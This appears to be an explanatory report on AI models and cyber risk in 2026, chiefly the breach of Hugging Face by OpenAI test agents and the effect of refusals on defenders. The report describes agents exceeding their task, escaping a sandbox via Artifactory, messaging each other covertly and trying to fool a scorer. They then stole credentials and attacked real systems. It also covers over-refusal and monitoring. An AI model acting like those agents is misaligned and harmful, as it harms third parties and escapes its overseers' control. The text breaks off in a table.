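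GLM-5.3 may have succeeded against Firefox and failed here because servers vary more than copies of Firefox do. Everyone on a given Firefox release runs nearly the same program, so an attacker can rehearse on a copy. An attacker working over the network has to use the server's replies to work out how it differs. GLM-5.3 did get the PHP exploit to work on its own copy. If this explanation is right, variety between servers protected many owners who hadn't planned it, and protected them much better against open models than against closed ones.

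The set-up also mattered in a public challenge, where the organiser put a Bitcoin key on a vulnerable PHP server and invited people to take it. For about the first ten hours the server offered only a fixed page, so no request reached the faulty code. Once a real PHP page was available, Mythos adapted Hacktron's existing exploits to a near-identical local copy in under two hours. Mythos never broke into the real server, because other contestants kept crashing it, but another contestant got in.

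Hacktron offers two explanations for the lack of mass break-ins. One is that criminals struggle to make money from most stolen data and risk prison. The other is that the attack needs a frontier model, while most attackers can use only open models without restrictions. If the second is right, refusals and hosted safeguards were protecting servers that their owners hadn't yet patched. Hacktron's test is consistent with that but can't show how many attackers were held back, and what October shows about open models in general is disputed.

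### What owners could still do

Restricting access gave the firewalls the most protection. Their administration page didn't need to be open to the internet, and Palo Alto estimated that only about 0.02% of its customers' devices had an exposed page and were affected. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026) reports that the company's severity score for the flaw falls from 9.2 out of 10 to 5.2 if only one dedicated machine can reach the page. But this remedy isn't available for public websites, which have to accept requests from strangers, or for browsers, which have to open pages written by strangers.

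Filtering helped less. Palo Alto's attack signatures require a subscription and work only if the owner routes traffic to the administration page through a particular kind of port, then decrypts and inspects it. Another firewall maker, Fortinet, recommended limits on the size and complexity of web requests. Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026) reports Fortinet's warning that these limits reduce exposure but don't replace the fix.

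Quick updating couldn't have protected most of the 24 firewalls. All versions were vulnerable, and on 22 October, the day before the attacks began, Palo Alto had not yet released a fix, although TechRadar describes the firewalls as running an outdated system. Some versions got a fix only on 29 or 30 October. By contrast, an ordinary update would have stopped the attacks on Plex media servers, which began on 17 October, a day after a public write-up. Plex had fixed the chain of four flaws in early August, so owners had more than two months to update.

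Choosing slower-moving software can also lengthen the gap before a fix arrives. Mozilla offers businesses an extended-support edition of Firefox that receives only security updates. Security.NL's *Mozilla dicht kritieke Firefox-lekken een week later ook in ESR-versies* reports that in July this edition got fixes for two critical flaws a week after the standard edition, although exploit code was already public. Owners still running PHP 8.1 or older got no official fix for PHP2Shell and had to rely on their operating system's supplier or on people such as Ondřej Surý, a Czech programmer. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, notes that volunteers did much of the patching.

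Wiz found that prompt action by owners cut the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

Some owners didn't know they were running the faulty code, because it was inside another product. By 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws, and 354 were still under investigation. Other owners installed updates that didn't remove the flaw they were meant to fix. The Alpine Linux project did this twice with GitLab, a system for storing code. It first installed the wrong version by accident. Its next upgrade lacked the fix because GitLab had put it in its own copy of the Ruby language, and Alpine was using a standard copy. Alpine found no evidence that attackers got in, but it rebuilt the system and reset every password.

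Separation works only as long as the boundary itself is sound. PHP2Shell alone gave the attackers the limited rights of the firewall's web server. They gained full control through Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that Palo Alto released its fixes for Fragnesia on 25 November. Firewalls with the PHP fix were already safe from this route, since the attackers needed PHP2Shell to reach Fragnesia. But installing either fix doesn't by itself remove a backdoor, and in October Dream believed the attackers still had access to the systems they had broken into.

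## What happened when models with reduced refusals reached real systems?

In 2026, models broke into real systems during tests without anyone having asked them to. Developers often switch off some safeguards when they test hacking skill, so these accidents offer rare evidence of how models with reduced refusals act against live targets. In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the public library of AI models, in July.

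### Four days in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found when OpenAI later let them examine about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their text. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, to read most of the material.

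Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, some got onto the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They also used that service to leave messages for each other. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next morning, agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials, and that afternoon they ran commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded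 four private code repositories and copied some private data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content accessed.

A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, so its defenders never had to remove the whole group.

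### What the refusal setting contributed

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this "operating under reduced safeguards", which is probably the better description because most of what OpenAI had switched off was hosted safeguards. The classifiers that block risky cyber work in its products were off. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's coding agent to stay within bounds, and without the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

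Sol, which is sold to the public, was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply with every request. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues understand that it wasn't helpful-only either, but OpenAI withheld some details of the model's training, so it's unclear how much it would have refused if a person had asked it to attack a company.

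Some agents were still reluctant. One read about the attack, judged it malicious and did not take part. Another declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using the stolen credentials. But of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many of them had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

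The research model's training may have mattered more than any setting OpenAI changed for the test. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings in ways nobody intended, so it did this more often. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. But the 95% figure doesn't prove that the research model was more prone to this than Sol, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind it launched.

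### What the test environment contributed

The agents escaped through Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI ran on its own machines to pass approved software packages into the sandboxes. They found several zero-days in it, which OpenAI couldn't have patched. But OpenAI had also chosen to connect supposedly isolated agents to one shared service, which let them find each other. An agent with permission to fetch packages could leave a message without an exploit by creating a folder and putting the message in the folder's name.

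Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several chances to intervene. Agents in training had used Artifactory to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the agents' shared login and blocked the known flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

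Some of the tasks were also impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By the formula from section four, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join in when the task was harder and when they could work longer.

The instructions told agents to use only the flaw they had been given. Agents worked out early on how to compute the hidden text without exploiting anything, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They tried to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI and Hugging Face put more weight on a search for answers. An AI classified the reasoning of 100 agents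 that joined in the peak hour and found that 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents adapted an exploit they found online for a publicly known Linux flaw (an N-day) and used it to take over a machine. Other agents regained administrator rights over Artifactory with key material that earlier agents had left where anyone on the network could read it. That day the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. OpenAI's fixes failed even though it knows more about its models' hacking skills than almost any other organisation does.

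### What Hugging Face's weaknesses contributed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, traces the break-in to two faults in how the company processed uploaded datasets. Both let a malicious dataset run code on a worker. Hugging Face's business depends on accepting files from strangers, so it couldn't shut off public access as the owners of the exposed firewalls could have. But the faults were in its own service, so it didn't have to wait for a vendor to fix them.

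Once the agents were inside, ordinary configuration determined how far they got. A compromised worker could read a credential for the tool that controls access to the clusters. Stored secrets included a key to Hugging Face's private network, and the agents used it to connect a machine they had hacked earlier, which a customer of the cloud provider Modal was renting. Afterwards Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

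Other controls held. When one Sol agent tried to use a stolen machine credential to list more of the system and read its secrets, the servers denied the requests. Another agent proposed a change to private source code, but nothing from it went into a release. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded failed. These failures did little to hinder the attacker, because agents posted what they had learned and hundreds of others tried something else.

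OpenAI describes the agents as having "successfully attack[ed] hardened production environments". Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face's network was in real use and had a competent security team. It was probably not hardened, though, given how many things the company tightened afterwards.

The breach required agents to go beyond their task, escape the sandbox and then find a way into Hugging Face. Because all three steps had to succeed, halving the chance of any one would have halved the chance of the breach, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into percentages. OpenAI controlled the first two steps and Hugging Face only the third.

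### Other developers' tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, reported that the tests had been misconfigured, so here too the first fault was in the test environment. A malicious package that Mythos 5 had put on PyPI, the public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. These systems were a different kind of target from Hugging Face, because the harm from a malicious package depends on people or their automated tools installing it.

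Incidents also occurred when Irregular, a security company, tested Meta and Google models. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has described incidents involving Irregular and AISI as separate from its own. Wijk and colleagues write that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. So OpenAI's research model can't be the whole explanation, even if its training made matters worse.

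In 122 runs with classifiers off, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. Those 10 runs are about 8% of the total, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4% to 14%.

A second AISI exercise, run entirely in simulation, tested whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack on out-of-bounds targets without being asked. Such attacks reach victims through software they already trust. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, completed the attack in 29.2% of runs with its cyber classifiers off. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Completing an attack requires both inclination and skill, so these rates alone can't show whether Astra attempts unauthorized attacks more often than Sol or only completes more of those it attempts.

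### Is there a run with refusals on?

Measuring what reduced refusals contributed would require running the same models on the same tasks with refusals and classifiers on, and counting the breaches. Nobody has published such a run for the Hugging Face case. AISI's simulation compares two models across 122 runs with classifiers off, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards either.

The closest available evidence is OpenAI's follow-up experiment, which measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses for research with the harness and instructions from its products. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the product setup. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, gives no absolute rates, and changed the harness and the instructions together. The experiment didn't test refusals,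 but the result suggests that telling a model clearly where to stop has a large effect.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that stray may be too small at this scale. If, in a hypothetical case, 5% of agents stray under the research instructions and 0.05% under the product's, the expected number that stray among 10,000 independent agents drops from 500 to five, but the chance that at least one does is still above 99%. Five agents might not have managed what 700 did together, but a single agent found both the credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers.

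OpenAI also reports that its product classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues didn't study the question, but think it likely that classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. Both claims are probably right. But ExploitGym consists of writing attacks, so a classifier that stops such work would have interrupted the authorised test as well as preventing the breach. It would not have had to distinguish a permitted target from a forbidden one, a judgement models had difficulty with when users falsely claimed permission.

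The auto-review system, which examines individual actions, is more relevant to that judgement. OpenAI ran it on records from the breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI has the most to gain from showing that its products are safer than its tests, and it made these estimates after learning what to look for.

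### Targets that nobody asked for

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to judge what a user asks for. In July, OpenAI's researchers made a legitimate request for agents to attack a specific program in a sandbox using a specific flaw. None of their requests mentioned Hugging Face. The agents chose it as a target several steps later, in pursuit of a score. A model that refuses every openly criminal request could still do this, because no person made such a request.

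The distinction isn't absolute, since agents received requests from one another. A coordinating agent assigned parts of the attack to others, and Wijk and colleagues think some may have treated these assignments as instructions. Refusal training could in principle extend to such messages. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels.

A person who wants to use a hosted model to steal from a company has to ask the model for help, and so may run into a refusal, a classifier or a ban. The July breach offers almost no evidence of how often these safeguards would stop such a person, because nobody involved was trying to get past them.

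The incident is evidence of what an attacker could do after getting past a model's safeguards. With classifiers off, OpenAI's agents got into a real company that had a working security team and spread through its systems within a day. But the agents had unusual resources. There were tens of thousands of them, some with far more computing time than OpenAI sells to customers, and most of the attacking agents ran on a model that outsiders can't get. Sol, which outsiders can buy, had a smaller part. One Sol agent got a Hugging Face server to run its code, but it used a method that another agent had already worked out.

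In one respect, the breach probably understates the danger from human attackers. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One of the main coordinating agents seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face's servers once it became clear that they had no connection to the test, whereas an extortionist with the same access would have had good reason to stay.

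## Do refusals hinder defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face's investigators had more trouble with refusals than the agents that had broken in did. They wanted a model to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face reports that it first tried hosted models, and that the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The company didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

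The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, and ran it on its own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. An AI-assisted alarm system had already caught the intrusion, so the refusals delayed the investigation but not the detection.

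### The asymmetry argument

Many security professionals already believed that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers, and the incident gave them an example. CNA quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, as warning of "an asymmetric disadvantage" if developers restrict honest defenders while attackers keep capable models. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal makes an analyst do the work by hand, while attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them.

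The harm a refusal does to either side is roughly the chance that it persists after any rewording, multiplied by how much worse the next-best option is. Both factors plausibly favour the attacker. An attacker writes the requests and can reword them or lie, whereas an investigator has to paste in whatever the intruder left behind, and rewording it would spoil the evidence. An attacker can also switch models freely, while a company may have rules about which services can see its data and has little time to approve a new one during an incident.

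Hugging Face's case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct a competent defender, but it doesn't show how easily criminals get around them. The intrusion came from OpenAI's own agents, whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off for a test. When Hugging Face published its account, it supposed that the intruder had either tricked a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one.

### Requests from a student competition

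In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues tried to measure how often models refuse defenders. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They used 2,390 messages from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They looked at three models from 2024 and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, such as "I can't help". By that count, the models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%.

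| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Mentioning authorisation or the competition | 21.8% |
| Without such a mention | 11.6% |

Requests containing any of the 11 listed attack words were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, but the published rates imply that they made up only about 5% of requests and roughly one in eight refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict refusals, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program using only the vocabulary and the authorisation claims scored 0.572, while one using a numerical summary of each message's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently refused messages that resembled harmful requests overall,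 and that resemblance is hard to avoid when the job is to understand an attack.

The result for authorisation is surprising because false claims of authorisation have helped real attackers. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models had learned to treat such claims as a trick. Students may also have mentioned the competition mainly when their requests looked bad, but this can't fully explain the result, because rewriting the messages to remove the claim cut refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%. Requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim had the highest refusal rate, 50%, although the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests. More recent tests, including one by Jones and colleagues, found that contract-like wording made models comply, so the effect may not have lasted beyond the 2024 models.

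The refusal counts are also rough. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and judged 35% to be refusals, whereas the automatic count gave 50%. One phrase on its list is "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis is probably too high. System hardening had the highest refusal rate of any task, at 43.8%, while the rate for log analysis was zero. Hugging Face's investigators were analysing logs when the safeguards stopped them, so the competition is a poor guide to the refusals defenders meet in 2026.

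Campbell and colleagues worry most about defensive agents, which may have no one to rephrase a refused request. If an agent had to make ten requests and each had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, it would get through all ten only 27% of the time. But the same calculation applies to an attacker's agent using the same model. The study shows that refusals hinder defenders, but it included no attackers, so it can't show that refusals hinder attackers less.

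### An incident in October, and a refused audit

A later case resembles Hugging Face's. SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a South Korean report that relays Axios, describes a break-in at OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in October 2026. The intruders took some customers' API keys, and the incident affected 1.4% of OpenCode's console users. Dax Raad, one of its creators, said the attack lasted 48 hours and his team ran its own AI agents continuously in response. Leading models helped at first, then began refusing when the investigation reached code that might be malicious.

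By 20 October, two days after Raad described the refusals, OpenCode had access to a less restricted OpenAI model. The account is Raad's own, and the report doesn't identify the models that refused or estimate the damage the delay caused. But it suggests that defenders can run into refusals partway through a job, after they have come to rely on the model.

Refusals can also hinder defenders before anyone attacks their system. *Open Models Open Harnesses Open Security* reports that the developers of OpenWorker, an open-source agent harness, asked Claude Code and Codex for a security review of their own code. Both refused, although Codex first mapped out possible lines of attack. The developers finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The article argues for open models, but its complaint is understandable because anyone can download OpenWorker's code and search it for flaws.

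When a refusal stops an audit like this, the owner may not fix a fault that an attacker later finds. A refusal policy can weaken targets while it hampers attackers, and the invented figures from the first section show how the two effects might balance. With refusals off, attacks succeeded 80% of the time on weak firms and 5% of the time on hardened ones. If 20% of firms are weak, an attack on a random firm succeeds 20% of the time. With refusals on, the rates were 48% and 3%, so the average falls to 12%.

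If refusals also stop some owners from finding their faults, more firms stay weak, and the average climbs back to 20% once 38% of firms are weak. That break-even point drops to about 29% if refused attackers carry on without a model, as in the later example, and to 20% if they can switch to an equally good model that doesn't refuse. In the last case, every audit that refusals prevent is a net loss. Nobody has measured how many audits refusals stop. The number may be small, since owners can switch models too, as OpenWorker's developers did.

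### Sorting the users

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". CNA quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, who wants AI companies to replace uniform refusals with controlled access for different users. OpenAI had given Hugging Face such access by 21 July, about eight days after Hugging Face locked out the last agents.

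In August OpenAI divided its trusted-access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find zero-days, build exploits and refuse fewer risky requests.

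The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* gives OpenAI's published figures for how often each model completes requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
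| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails around Sol barely changed its rate, probably because the refusals trained into the model were still there. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because Sol through Daybreak Blue beat GPT-5.6-Cyber at building exploits on the standard version of ExploitBench. How often Sol refuses must therefore depend heavily on how the task is presented. Blue could still help an investigator despite the 2.0% rate, which measures building attacks and not reading logs.

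The specialist model has shown some defensive value. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google has fixed them. But the model did worse than ordinary Sol at finding flaws and writing reports, which many defenders need more than a finished exploit.

To join Daybreak, users must verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in.

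Anthropic also has a verification programme for defenders. According to CNA, Claude Fable 5 hands cybersecurity questions to an older model, so unverified users get a weaker answer instead of none. In June the US government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and Axios reports that the controls shut out users in allied countries and foreign nationals living in the US. Dozens of security leaders warned that this could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a vetted group.

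### Judging the request

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that developers ignore the user's stated purpose and rate the technical content of each request on five dimensions. Most of them work at Irregular, which tested Meta's and Google's models. Their example is a request to find files in cloud storage whose names suggest they contain passwords, copy them and delete the access logs. Three leading models refused one version of this request and complied with another that differed only in its opening words.

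| Dimension | What the rating measures | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The harm if the user is an attacker | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | The expertise in the model's answer | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

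Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and risk measures the harm that would follow. Benefit and frequency estimate what defenders lose if the model refuses. Each developer then sets its own rule. For example, a strict rule might allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit.

The ratings would probably have helped in the cases above. Linder and colleagues rate searching a traffic log for signs of intrusion as a significant defensive benefit. They rate scanning private code for common flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack, but a meaningful one if the user also asks for exploits. Under a moderate rule, OpenWorker's developers could have received a list of flaws but perhaps not working exploits.

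The framework can't help a penetration tester, whose requests have the same content as an intruder's. An attacker can also split an intrusion into harmless-looking requests, since each one is rated separately, and Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that judging single prompts is not enough. Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, so a developer would need to automate the ratings before using the framework. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the ratings with verification, so that more thoroughly verified users get a more permissive rule.

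### A small firm on a Saturday night

A dental practice with a dozen staff that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night may never have heard of Daybreak. It would have to prove its identity, sign statements and perhaps buy a hardware key before it got any help. OpenCode seems to have got access within days, but it builds AI tools, and its co-creator's complaints on social media reach the press. The practice might wait longer, and an attack can be over in hours.

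Running an open-weight model would avoid the wait. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have one tested and ready before an incident. Bianco points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business and that most organisations lack the expertise to switch in a crisis. The practice could rent GLM-5.2 from an outside provider instead, but it would then send its logs, and any passwords in them, to another company.

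Judging requests by content would help this firm most, because it requires no approval and the firm mostly needs help reading logs and fixing security holes. Trusted access would help it mainly through suppliers. The Next Web reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's models into their security products and services. The benefit to the firm would then depend on what it can afford and how well the supplier uses the model.

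An organisation with some technical staff can do more for itself. Bianco recommends tracking how often a model refuses the organisation's own security tasks and keeping a fallback. His employer, Cisco, sells security services, so the advice suits its interests, but the test takes little effort and would reveal a refusal before it matters.

### When an approved account is stolen

Trusted access gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts. OpenAI's model would complete 95% of advanced attack requests for a thief who took over an account with Daybreak Red, up from 1.5% without it. Even Blue provides a capable model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts.

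Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations have approved accounts and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of an account in a year. The chance that at least one organisation does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A hardware key makes it much harder to steal a login, but it doesn't stop someone from copying an API key out of a file. Selling the models through large suppliers also increases the number of employees who can misuse them.

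A breach of this kind may already have happened. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* relays a Fortune report that an unauthorised group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos programme and kept using it, though not for attacks. This is a second-hand account from an investment site, so it deserves caution.

Developers can limit the damage from a stolen API key by restricting which models it can access. Security vendor GajShield's post *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000* reports that thieves ran up that bill on a key belonging to METR, a model evaluator. METR said the key worked only with public models, so the thieves got no access that a paying customer couldn't have had.

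## Do open-weight models make refusals irrelevant?

Hosted safeguards constrain only people who have to use the developer's servers. Baptista and Chen report that when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. At first, it gave only selected security partners access. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu planned to publish the weights two weeks later, and that the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after that.

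When a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards that go with them are the trained refusals. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also permanently loses the ability to improve its safeguards as weaknesses emerge.

The protection that refusals by Claude and ChatGPT still provide depends on how capable open-weight models are and how long they take to catch up.

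### Thousands of altered copies

By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CBS News later counted more than 8,000. The number of different models is probably much smaller, since people upload the same one in several sizes and formats. The listings also don't show how many people use a model or for what. Some users in the WXXI report wanted pornography, and one person on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls.

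Free tools that automate the editing account for much of the growth. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says the editing used to require a senior data scientist and now requires an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. That can be true only of small models, because Anthropic used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time to make its altered copy of GLM-5.3, and a $400 laptop could not run it. Most of the listed models are probably much weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3.

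An attacker who wants an exploit may not need an altered copy. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, gave Zhipu's previous model 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and publicly known tricks for getting past refusals didn't help much and often made its answers vaguer. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit over as many as 300 turns.

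Other testers found the same pattern. Irregular ran the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. These models' refusals mostly stop people who say they mean harm.

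Some safeguards can survive the release of a model's weights. Early research suggests that leaving material on biological weapons out of the training data makes a model less useful for building them. This would be harder for hacking, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. But developers can choose how much to train a model in attack skills. Axios reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks to make it better at finding flaws. Without that training, the model would probably have been worse at hacking, whether or not users altered it.

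### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between their releases. The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two leading open-weight models it tested in mid-2026.

CAISI made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2. Alexander Barry made one for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from cyber tests.

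| Who measured | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

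The lag is longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long chain of steps. On AISI's 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It can't tell whether the model stalled because it didn't know how to do the next step or lost track of a long job. If it lost track, a better agent harness might shorten the lag without anyone training a new model.

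These figures all measure how quickly open-weight models caught up with past closed ones. AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A US government estimate puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Barry's index gives six to seven. An open-weight model can nearly match Mythos Preview on exploits and still be well behind on other work, so a single lag for "cyber" hides differences between tasks.

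#### Kimi K3 and the jump to GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how uneven an open-weight model's skills can be. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, just before Moonshot published the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results alongside those of GLM-5.2 and the strongest US models, which the testers ran with their hosted safeguards off.

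| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
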